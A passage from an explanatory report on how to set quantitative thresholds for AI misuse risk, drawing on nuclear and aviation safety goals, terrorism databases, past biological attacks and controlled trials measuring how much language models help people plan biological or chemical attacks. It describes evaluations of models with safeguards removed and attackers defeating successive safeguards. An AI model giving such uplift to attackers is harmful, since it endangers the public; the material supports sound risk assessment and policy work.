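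NRC staff mainly use the goals to judge the agency's own rules, and the surrogates to judge changes that plant operators propose. For example, if a plant's estimated core-damage frequency exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year, they expect its operator to propose only changes that don't raise it. Before ordering improvements beyond the legal minimum at an existing plant, staff check whether the safety gain would be substantial, and then whether it would justify the cost.

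According to White, the staff's draft rule of March 2023 would have made the goals binding for new kinds of reactor by requiring applicants to show that a plant met the numerical objectives. The commissioners rejected this and told the staff to let applicants propose their own measure of risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The Safety Goals still had their 1986 wording when the NRC published its history that August.

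### Britain's two limits

British nuclear regulators set an upper and a lower limit on risk, whereas American regulators use one number. Koessler and colleagues report that the limits for a member of the public are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British law, this means an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

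Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 neighbours each face a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which is inside the band. Over 40 years, 0.4 deaths would be expected, and a filter that halves the risk would save 0.2 lives. If a life is valued at £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a filter that cost £500,000, but the British operator must install it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the filter cost £20 million, the operator could refuse. At some prices in between, the operator and the inspector would have to argue about whether the disproportion is gross.

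The NRC's advisers proposed something similar in 1980. Each of their rules had an upper limit and a lower goal, and plants were to keep making improvements that cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted. In 1983 the commission removed "as low as reasonably achievable" from its goals and applied the cost test mostly to plants that missed a goal.

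One advantage of the British scheme for AI is that it depends less on the exact risk estimate. The limits are a factor of 100 apart, so a risk near the middle of the band will usually stay inside it even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of three. The developer would still have to add every safeguard whose cost was not grossly excessive. But the band only helps if it is wider than the uncertainty in the estimate, and the nuclear estimates above changed by a factor of 10,000.

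### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators derive their best-known number from accident records. In the account given by Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and about 10% of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That makes one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step. If a large airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of the total:

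1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

A failure condition is the loss or malfunction of something the aircraft needs, such as all of its flight instruments, whether one component fault causes it or several. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to catastrophic conditions. Less severe conditions have looser limits of 1 in 10 million if "hazardous" and 1 in 100,000 if "major".

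The derivation assumes that new aircraft should be at least as safe as old ones, and doesn't consider how many deaths passengers would accept. This assumption is easier to defend than an arbitrary number, but only an industry with a long and fairly good safety record can use it. The figure of 100 failure conditions is also an assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 of them could meet the limit for each one and still have ten times the total risk allowed. European regulators nevertheless plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over cities, according to the Federation, although these aircraft may fail in quite different ways.

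The FAA has never relied on the number alone. Its 1988 guidance presented such probabilities as a support for experienced engineering judgment, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced it, does the same. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they think that failure is. The new guidance accompanies a revised regulation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). According to a summary held by NIST, the US standards agency, the regulation aims to make assessments more comprehensive and consistent and to reduce risk from new flight-control technology.

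The FAA exempts some equipment, including escape slides and emergency lighting, from the probability analysis. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment.

### How well the estimates have held up

Core damage is just common enough for its actual rate to be compared with the target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, in which the target rate would produce half an accident on average. They have had one major core meltdown at a commercial plant, at Three Mile Island, which would not be surprising at that rate. Worldwide, the target rate would produce an average of two accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Five large reactors have suffered meltdowns: one at Three Mile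 Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A single tsunami disabled the three at Fukushima, so the five meltdowns were not independent. If they had been, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing that many at the target rate. Counted as three accidents, the record is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000.

The operating record is consistent with the target but does not show that reactors meet it. The record includes Chernobyl, which was not built to American goals, and leaves out some partial meltdowns in small early reactors that would raise the count. The limit on large early releases is ten times lower, and operating experience provides even less evidence about whether reactors meet it.

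Individual risk studies give more reason for doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors was much less reliable in service than the risk studies assumed.

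Analysts also miss whole categories of failure. The first full study of American reactor risks appeared in 1975. When the NRC assessed five plants in 1990, it had to include failures that the earlier analysts had not fully recognised, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps and single causes that disable several systems together. It also removed some excessive caution from the earlier analysis and identified new ways to stop an accident in progress.

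Experience can hardly test the aviation limit, because a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion flight-hours. The Boeing 737 MAX suggests that the danger may lie in how failures are classified rather than in the probability calculation. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so it classified the failure as less than catastrophic, which exempted it from both the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single points of failure. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does so.

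### Whether AI is similar enough

Nuclear analysts have seen few meltdowns but many failures of common parts such as valves, so they can estimate the chance of a rare disaster by combining the failure rates of those parts. A modeller of AI risk can similarly split an attack into stages, but has far less data on how often each stage fails. Few terrorists have tried to grow a virus, and those who tried did not report their failure rates.

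Reactors also stay the same for decades, so one study of Surry could support limits for a whole fleet. The NRC said the surrogates came from extensive accident research and risk studies on existing reactors, and claimed validity only for that generation. AI developers release new models every few months, and users connect them to new tools after release. A test score can serve as a surrogate only if someone keeps checking that it still corresponds to the same chance of a successful attack.

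The most serious difference is that attackers adapt. Two independent safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will fail together once in a million, and much of a reactor's calculated safety comes from multiplying probabilities this way. An AI model's safeguards don't fail independently under attack, because an attacker who gets past one will study the next and may publish the method. When the NRC issued its safety goals for trial in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Misuse of AI is the same kind of risk. The FAA's treatment of escape slides may be the better precedent, because the FAA specifies the safeguard and tests whether it works when nobody can calculate a meaningful probability.

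Supporters of risk thresholds can fairly reply that nuclear regulators did not wait for reliable estimates either. No method for calculating a reactor's overall risk existed until the 1975 study. The NRC's advisers recommended numerical goals just four years later, while admitting that many decisions would still depend mainly on engineering judgment. In 1987 they argued that, despite the limits of risk analysis, staff and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals than without them. The goals also gave analysts a reason to improve the estimates.

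The reply justifies setting a goal early, but not relying on it for protection. In 1986 American reactors already had to meet extensive rules on containment, backup cooling and emergency planning, and the goals were an extra check on whether those rules were good enough. The rules still applied if the estimates were wrong. The surrogates could be far too strict without shutting down the industry, because most plants already met them. AI has no comparable body of tested rules, and a capability threshold 20,000 times too strict would probably forbid models that millions of people use.

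A government could still copy the NRC's two-year trial period. The NRC used it to check whether its safety goals would have changed a few earlier decisions. Most would have stayed the same, though the results depended on how officials applied the goals and treated uncertainty. A government could similarly test a proposed AI limit on models that companies have already released. If the limit ruled out all of them or none of them, the government would need to review it before enforcing it.

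## What past attacks show about how often mass killing is attempted

The calculation of added harm begins with the attempt rate, the number of serious attempts at an attack each year. The main evidence for this rate comes from a few databases that researchers compile from news reports. These databases contain many bombings but hardly any attempts to kill thousands of people with a disease.

### What counts as an attempt

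The best-known database of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database, which belongs to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021). An attack counts if someone attempted it, even if it failed, as when a bomb doesn't explode. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the database leaves out foiled plots, which would include a bomb that police find in a garage.

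Whether an attack is counted also depends on the attacker's motive. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an incident must meet at least two of three conditions to be included: a political, economic, religious or social goal; an aim to intimidate people beyond the victims; and civilian targets. A loner who simply wants to kill as many people as possible might meet only the third.

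Comparing years is also risky. The index cards for 1993 went missing, and collection methods changed in 1998, 2008 and 2012. Because START lost its funding, the data end in 2020, two years before the first popular AI chatbots. They therefore can't show whether chatbots have changed the number of attacks.

START keeps a separate database for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that does include foiled and abandoned plots. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) lists 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024. Of these, 284 were attempted or completed attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, had 517 events and also covered "proto-plots", or plans at a very early stage.

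Very few of these people could have started a pandemic or wanted to. Rose Hadshar reviewed past groups and asked which would have sought a pandemic agent if the biology had been easier. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports the result as about 2.5 expected cases since 1970, from one strong candidate and six possible ones.

The table shows the result of using each count in the earlier toy case, in which a government tolerates 100 added deaths a year and a successful attack kills 50,000 people. The last column applies only if AI does not change the number of attempts.

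| What counts as an attempt | Recorded | Per year | Tolerable rise in an attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event in the weapons database, including abandoned plots | 593 | 17 | 0.012 percentage points |
| An attack carried out or attempted | 284 | 8 | 0.025 points |
| The same, with a biological agent or toxin | 28 | 0.8 | 0.25 points |
| A group that would plausibly have sought a pandemic agent | about 2.5 | 0.05 | 4 points |

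The tolerable rise varies more than 300-fold depending on how an attempt is defined. The bottom row fits the toy case best, because the equation should include only attempts at an attack that could kill 50,000 people. Few of the 593 events qualify. For example, 22 are attacks by anti-abortion activists, who usually used a foul-smelling acid. But the bottom row depends on one reviewer's guesses about what seven groups would have done.

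These attacks killed at least 546 people. Binder found confirmed deaths in 65 of the 284, which is 23%, although the report gives 31.3%. Binder also labels the share of events that reached an attack as "success", even though the 284 include attempts that failed. Anyone who used that column to estimate the probability of success would get a figure that is much too high.

Leaving out ordinary criminals excludes some of the deadliest perpetrators. Binder's team also keeps records on 541 individual perpetrators, of whom 12 carried out plots that killed five or more people. Those 12 killed 203 people in total, and all were criminals with no ideological motive. Only one is known to have had an advanced education.

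### Three biological attackers

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to keep voters at home during a county election. The group had money, a laboratory and a nurse to run the project. It was the largest biological attack in American history, and it made 751 people ill but killed nobody. Health officials first blamed careless food handling and learned the truth a year later, after the group's leaders had turned on one another. Without that falling-out, the attack might still be mistaken for accidental food poisoning.

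Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the apocalypse, is the clearest case of people who wanted to kill on a huge scale. Its members included trained scientists, and it probably had hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it repeatedly released what it believed to be botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, apparently without harming anyone. Righetti cites research that attributes these failures to contaminated equipment and a lack of hands-on skill. One procedure that the cult seems to have failed to master took a skilled researcher in a leading laboratory six months to learn. The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin were deadlier, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

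Counting attacks can also mislead, because one group may be responsible for many of them. Binder's data include 27 attacks in Japan, largely because of the Aum cult. Treating them as 27 independent attempts would count one team's repeated mistakes as those of many teams.

The sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had the skill that Aum lacked. The letters killed five Americans and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins died by suicide before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself confirm the FBI's conclusion. The letters advised their readers to take penicillin, which suggests the sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Righetti mentions a suspected motive of winning support for anthrax vaccine research.

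Aum lacked the skill to cause the mass death it wanted, while the anthrax mailer had the skill but probably didn't want to kill on that scale. This gives some reason to worry about AI models that teach laboratory skills, since they would help a group like Aum more than a scientist like Ivins. Aum's failures also offer little reassurance, because they depended on a shortage of that kind of help.

### What fifty quiet years can prove

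No terrorist has ever killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Suppose the chance of such an attack is r every year. The chance of seeing none in 50 years is then (1 − r)⁵⁰. Statisticians usually reject any value of r that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they would keep satisfies:

(1 − r)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 ÷ 50 = 6%

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly chance of an event is about 3 ÷ n after n years without one, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

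An upper limit of 6% a year is very weak reassurance. If each attack killed 50,000 people, expected deaths could still be as high as 3,000 a year. Lowering the limit to the toy case's acceptable rate of 0.002 successful attacks a year would take 1,500 years without an attack.

The record still constrains the attempt rate multiplied by the success probability, which rules out some combinations. With 20 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success per attempt would lead to about ten successes in 50 years, and the probability of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 20,000. With a 0.1% chance, one success would be expected, and the probability of seeing none would be 37%. With a 0.01% chance, that probability rises to 90%. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the baseline is 0.1% or 0.01%, and the result of the toy case depended heavily on which was right.

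The rule also assumes that the yearly chance never changes. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a reply by statisticians to a study of terrorism, gives an example. In 1864 no US president had ever been killed in office, so a forecaster relying on history would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years, but there were three. The rule of three would have done better, since 75 years without an assassination allow a yearly chance of up to 4%. At 4%, the probability of three or more assassinations in 40 years is about one in five.

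### The sizes of attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, the study that prompted the reply. They took a record of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The largest remaining attack killed about 500. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the larger attacks in each sample, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would be as deadly as the one on New York.

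They put the probability at 11–35% over the whole period. The range comes mostly from the choice of curve, since all three curves they tried fit the data. A power law, under which attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare, gave 30–35%. Two curves that fall faster gave 19% and 11%. An attack of that size was therefore not especially surprising, even judging only by the smaller ones.

The power law is unreliable for much bigger attacks. It implies that an attack that killed 50,000 people would be 58 times as rare as one that killed 2,749, or about one every 6,500 years. But the curves already differ by a factor of three at 2,749 deaths and diverge further beyond it. Most of the data also come from bombs and guns, which kill only people nearby. A contagious virus keeps spreading, so the sizes of bombings are a poor guide to the size of an epidemic. Clauset and Woodard found that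 unconventional weapons had a greater tendency towards very large attacks, but that attacks with them were rare at every size.

The variation in the number of attacks is more useful for estimating the attempt rate. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. For 2012–2021, the forecast chance of another attack on the scale of New York was 4–12% at 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% at 2,000 and 64–94% at 10,000. No single attack in that decade seems to have been as deadly, unless the Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis in August 2014, spread over many villages and several days, count as one event. A forecast of 19–46% would be compatible with such an attack either happening or not happening.

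### Rates borrowed from other crimes

To estimate the rate of a crime that nobody has committed before, an analyst can start from the rate of a similar crime, called a reference class. Righetti collects several reference classes for the release of an engineered virus by an individual or a very small group. The right-hand column shows how many attempts a year each rate would produce among 20 million people, roughly the number of science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model.

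| Reference class | Rate per person per year | Attempts a year among 20 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots | 1 in 3 million | 7 |
| Mass shootings, United States | 1 in 12 million | 1.7 |
| Public mass shootings, United States | 1 in 66 million | 0.3 |
| Science graduates pursuing a biological agent other than a toxin | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 |
| Plots to kill a US president | 1 in 400 million | 0.05 |

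Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than pilot suicide or mass shootings, and treats the rate of plots against presidents as close to a best guess for it. However, the report gives two rates for those plots that differ about 30-fold. The appendix divides 32 plots by some 175 million adults over nearly 80 years and correctly gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The main text gives "32 per 400M people-years", as if all 32 plots had occurred in 400 million person-years. Righetti used several methods to choose attempt rates of 0.01 to 0.3 per million people a year, depending on training, so the error doesn't feed directly into them. But it makes the higher rates look better supported than they are.

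The true rate could be higher than the recorded rate because records miss some plots. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists believed that more than ten people a year seriously intend to use it. American state and local police have no general duty to report ideological plots they stop. Other countries publish even less, which is probably why more than a third of the perpetrators in Binder's records operated in the United States.

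Counts of past attempts also miss people who would attack if they could but are deterred by the difficulty. A mass shooter needs only a gun and a few hours, while somebody who expects to spend a year on a virus for a 1% chance of success will probably do something else. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and in 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up on a chemical weapon, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and returned to chemicals before police intervened.

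Finally, attackers copy each other. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and Binder's data include separate surges of attacks by Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State. The statisticians who replied to Clauset and Woodard recommend models in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. If the first successful biological attack inspired imitators, the average rate before it would not reliably predict the rate in the years after.

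### Whether AI brings in new attackers

In the toy case, new attackers alone were enough to exceed the limit. Righetti assumes that a sufficiently capable model would double the share of science graduates who make an attempt.

The historical evidence for this effect is mixed. Biological knowledge and equipment have become far easier to obtain since 2000, yet ideological plots with unconventional weapons have generally declined, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten events in Binder's data. Covid-19 does not seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or the Islamic State's interest in biological weapons either. But the 12 plots that switched to conventional weapons suggest that some attackers choose whichever weapon they can manage. Binder's data also stop in mid-2024, when AI models were much weaker. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, warn against exaggerating the threat but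 think that the potential for a true mass-casualty attack will persist and might grow.

Some people with extreme aims already use chatbots. In May 2025, a man who thought people should stop having children bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and investigators said he had used an AI program to research explosives. Fear of AI may also motivate attacks. McCabe (2026) examines that risk in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* by looking at anti-AI violence so far and at how earlier terrorist causes emerged. Attackers motivated by fear of AI would be hard to include in the equation, because no single company's model would be responsible for them.

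### How insurers price an attack without precedent

Insurers have to charge for terrorism cover whether or not they can predict attacks. The 2001 attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars, and many stopped offering terrorism cover. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer it and shares their losses from very large attacks.

Modelling firms now supply insurers with catalogues of hypothetical attacks, each with a place, a weapon and an estimated loss. An insurer can add up everything it covers within range of a truck bomb at a given address, and turn away new customers there if paying the total would bankrupt it. It can do this without knowing how likely the bomb is, but it needs a probability to set a premium. For example, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $500 million adds $500,000 a year to the premiums, before expenses and profit. Such probabilities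 come largely from expert judgment, and competition then changes the price.

Terrorism premiums are therefore poor evidence of how often attacks are attempted. They are least informative about the attacks most relevant here, because the federal programme absorbs much of the worst losses and many policies exclude biological and nuclear attacks where the law allows.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would probably improve estimates of the harm per attack, but it would not reduce uncertainty about the number of attempts.

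### Cybercrime has the opposite problem

Cybercrime is frequent enough for changes in its rate to be detectable. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, and cybercriminals try again the next day if an attack fails. If a certain kind of attack happens 1,650 times a year, a 10% rise will usually be distinguishable from chance within a year. If there are 20 biological attempts a year, detecting a rise to 30, which was enough to exceed the limit in the toy case, would take about four years of complete records before the change and four years after it. The existing records are far from complete.

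Attempts can be hard to count even when data are plentiful. An automated scan of a million computers could count as one attempt, a million or none, and many victims never report a break-in. It is also hard to tell whether AI contributed to a rise in attacks, because criminals rarely say whether a model helped them.

The advantage also shrinks as the attacks get bigger. Hackers have cut off electricity to large numbers of people only a few times, most famously in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and investigators linked both attacks to the Russian state. There are no recorded cases of hackers causing a months-long national blackout, just as there are none of engineered pandemics, and counts of phishing emails can't make up for that missing data.

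## What controlled trials show about how much AI helps

Hardly any attackers on record had a capable AI model, so past attacks can't be used to estimate how much a model raises the chance of success. Researchers estimate this with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with a control group that usually has only the internet. Most published trials concern biological weapons and end with participants writing a plan that experts grade. A few take place in a laboratory, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous work.

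### Trials of attack planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial, begun in summer 2023, in which the research institute RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about two trials out of three). But a trial with 15 teams can reliably detect only a very large effect, one where the average team with a model beats about 93% of the teams without one, even if the teams are split evenly.

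In May 2025 Anthropic reported a clear effect in the system card (a developer's account of a model and its tests) for its Claude 4 models. Groups of 8 to 10 hired participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic removed the models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported these results as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical errors.

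Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 percentage points for both the control and Opus 4 groups. If those are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.7.

Anthropic also set a harder task, asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, and those using its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 1.97 times as high as theirs. The two trials were not quite comparable, because participants had two days in the first and four in the second. The extra time also helped the control group, whose average score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with the earlier control group, participants using Opus 4.5 would have scored 2.4 times as high.

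Claude Mythos Preview was the next major model to raise the score, in April 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 without a model to 0.68, about 2.5 times as high.

| Model | Uplift on an attack plan | Uplift on a virology protocol, PhD-level biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 times | 1.32 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times | |
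| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 1.97 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | about 2.5 times |

The upward trend is more convincing than any single figure, since each figure comes from a small trial. However, the trend comes from only one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

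Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, have since run a much larger trial. Their 527 participants had little training in the relevant science and planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some planned without the model and used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

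Biology showed the least uplift of the four, which seems to contradict Anthropic's results. The model, the participants and the grading all differed, so it is hard to tell why. The rule is also strict. It makes false alarms rare, but a model that greatly improved new plans and barely improved revised ones would not meet it. The experts' estimate of success may be more useful for risk modelling. They gave the average biological plan made with the model a 2.6% chance of causing the intended 100 or more casualties. That resembles the success probability in the equation, although it is a judgment about plans that nobody carried out.

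A trial can also use another AI model as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned with either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Beam users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial measures uplift only relative to another model, and that baseline changes as new models are released.

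### Where Anthropic's cut-offs came from

In May 2025 Anthropic said that an uplift of 2.8 times or less in its planning trial would keep risk acceptable, and that one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. It attributed both figures to a "threat analysis" and said that its best estimates of real-world uplift relied on a probabilistic model. This resembles deriving a threshold from an acceptable level of risk, but Anthropic published neither the calculation nor the amount of harm it considered acceptable.

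Anthropic's other documents from that month suggest that it had little confidence in any such calculation. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the capability threshold in words, as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic technical training in making or using these weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it could not yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe or the expected damage, so it interpreted its safeguards standard largely qualitatively.

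No model could have reached the upper cut-off, an uplift of 5 times. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also offered an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

A fixed ratio also permits very different amounts of harm, depending on the baseline rate at which attackers succeed without AI. Suppose that a 2.8-fold uplift in the trial meant a 2.8-fold rise in an attacker's chance of success. In the toy case with 20 attempts a year, that would add 180 deaths a year if the baseline is 0.01%, 1,800 if it is 0.1% and 18,000 if it is 1%. A company can't know whether 2.8 is acceptable without choosing a baseline.

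Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the lower cut-off, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter safeguards. This was the right way to read the result, given how wide the interval was.

For the virology trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two signals in advance: an uplift above 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18. It called these highly conservative and did not tie them to an estimate of harm. Opus 4.5 met neither, with an uplift of 1.97 times and an average of 5.8 failures. Mythos Preview apparently met both, with an uplift of about 2.5 times and an average of 4.3 failures, if the scoring had not changed. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, because experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak at new approaches. It acknowledged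 that such decisions increasingly depend on subjective judgment, since the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests.

### Trials in a laboratory

Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out even a good plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, partly because everyone did surprisingly well.

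Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers, and limited the other 76 to the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

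The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

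That interval is too wide to show whether the added deaths would exceed the toy case's limit of 100 a year. If a factor of 1.42 applied to a whole attack with a baseline of 0.1%, it would add 420 deaths a year. The ends of the interval correspond to 260 fewer deaths and 1,620 more.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show the physical steps. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use, and participants who used them more did not do better. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

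The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If so, trials of novices could underestimate how much AI would help a trained attacker.

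### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues sized their trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Both this assumption and outside forecasts were too optimistic. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

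The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the share who succeed without AI and p₁ the share who succeed with it. The 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power. As success becomes rarer, the difference on the bottom shrinks and its square shrinks much faster.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
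|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 3,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the toy case, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.8% would add 8,000 deaths a year. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues would need 6,800 people to detect that rise. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend a total of about a million hours in the laboratory. If success rates in the existing trial had been this low, there would have been a nearly even chance that nobody in the control group succeeded, and a one in four chance that nobody with AI did.

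Researchers can learn more from a small trial by measuring partial progress, because every participant then provides information. This let Anthropic detect a difference with groups of 8 to 10. But partial progress may not lead to success. In one task in Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group was ahead at every step until the last, which fewer participants completed than in the other group.

### From a trial to an attacker's chance of success

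The equation uses the probability that a real attempt succeeds, and even a perfectly graded score on a plan may be a poor guide to that probability. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably ruin a virology protocol. Protocols written with Opus 4 averaged 8.36 critical failures out of 18, and those written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. If the failures were independent, the chance of a flawless protocol would rise 70-fold, from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 1,100, while the average score rose by a third. Failures are not independent, since a skilled person avoids many at once. The Opus 4.5 group also had more time. Still, the example shows that an uplift of "two times" on a rubric could correspond to very different changes in the probability of success.

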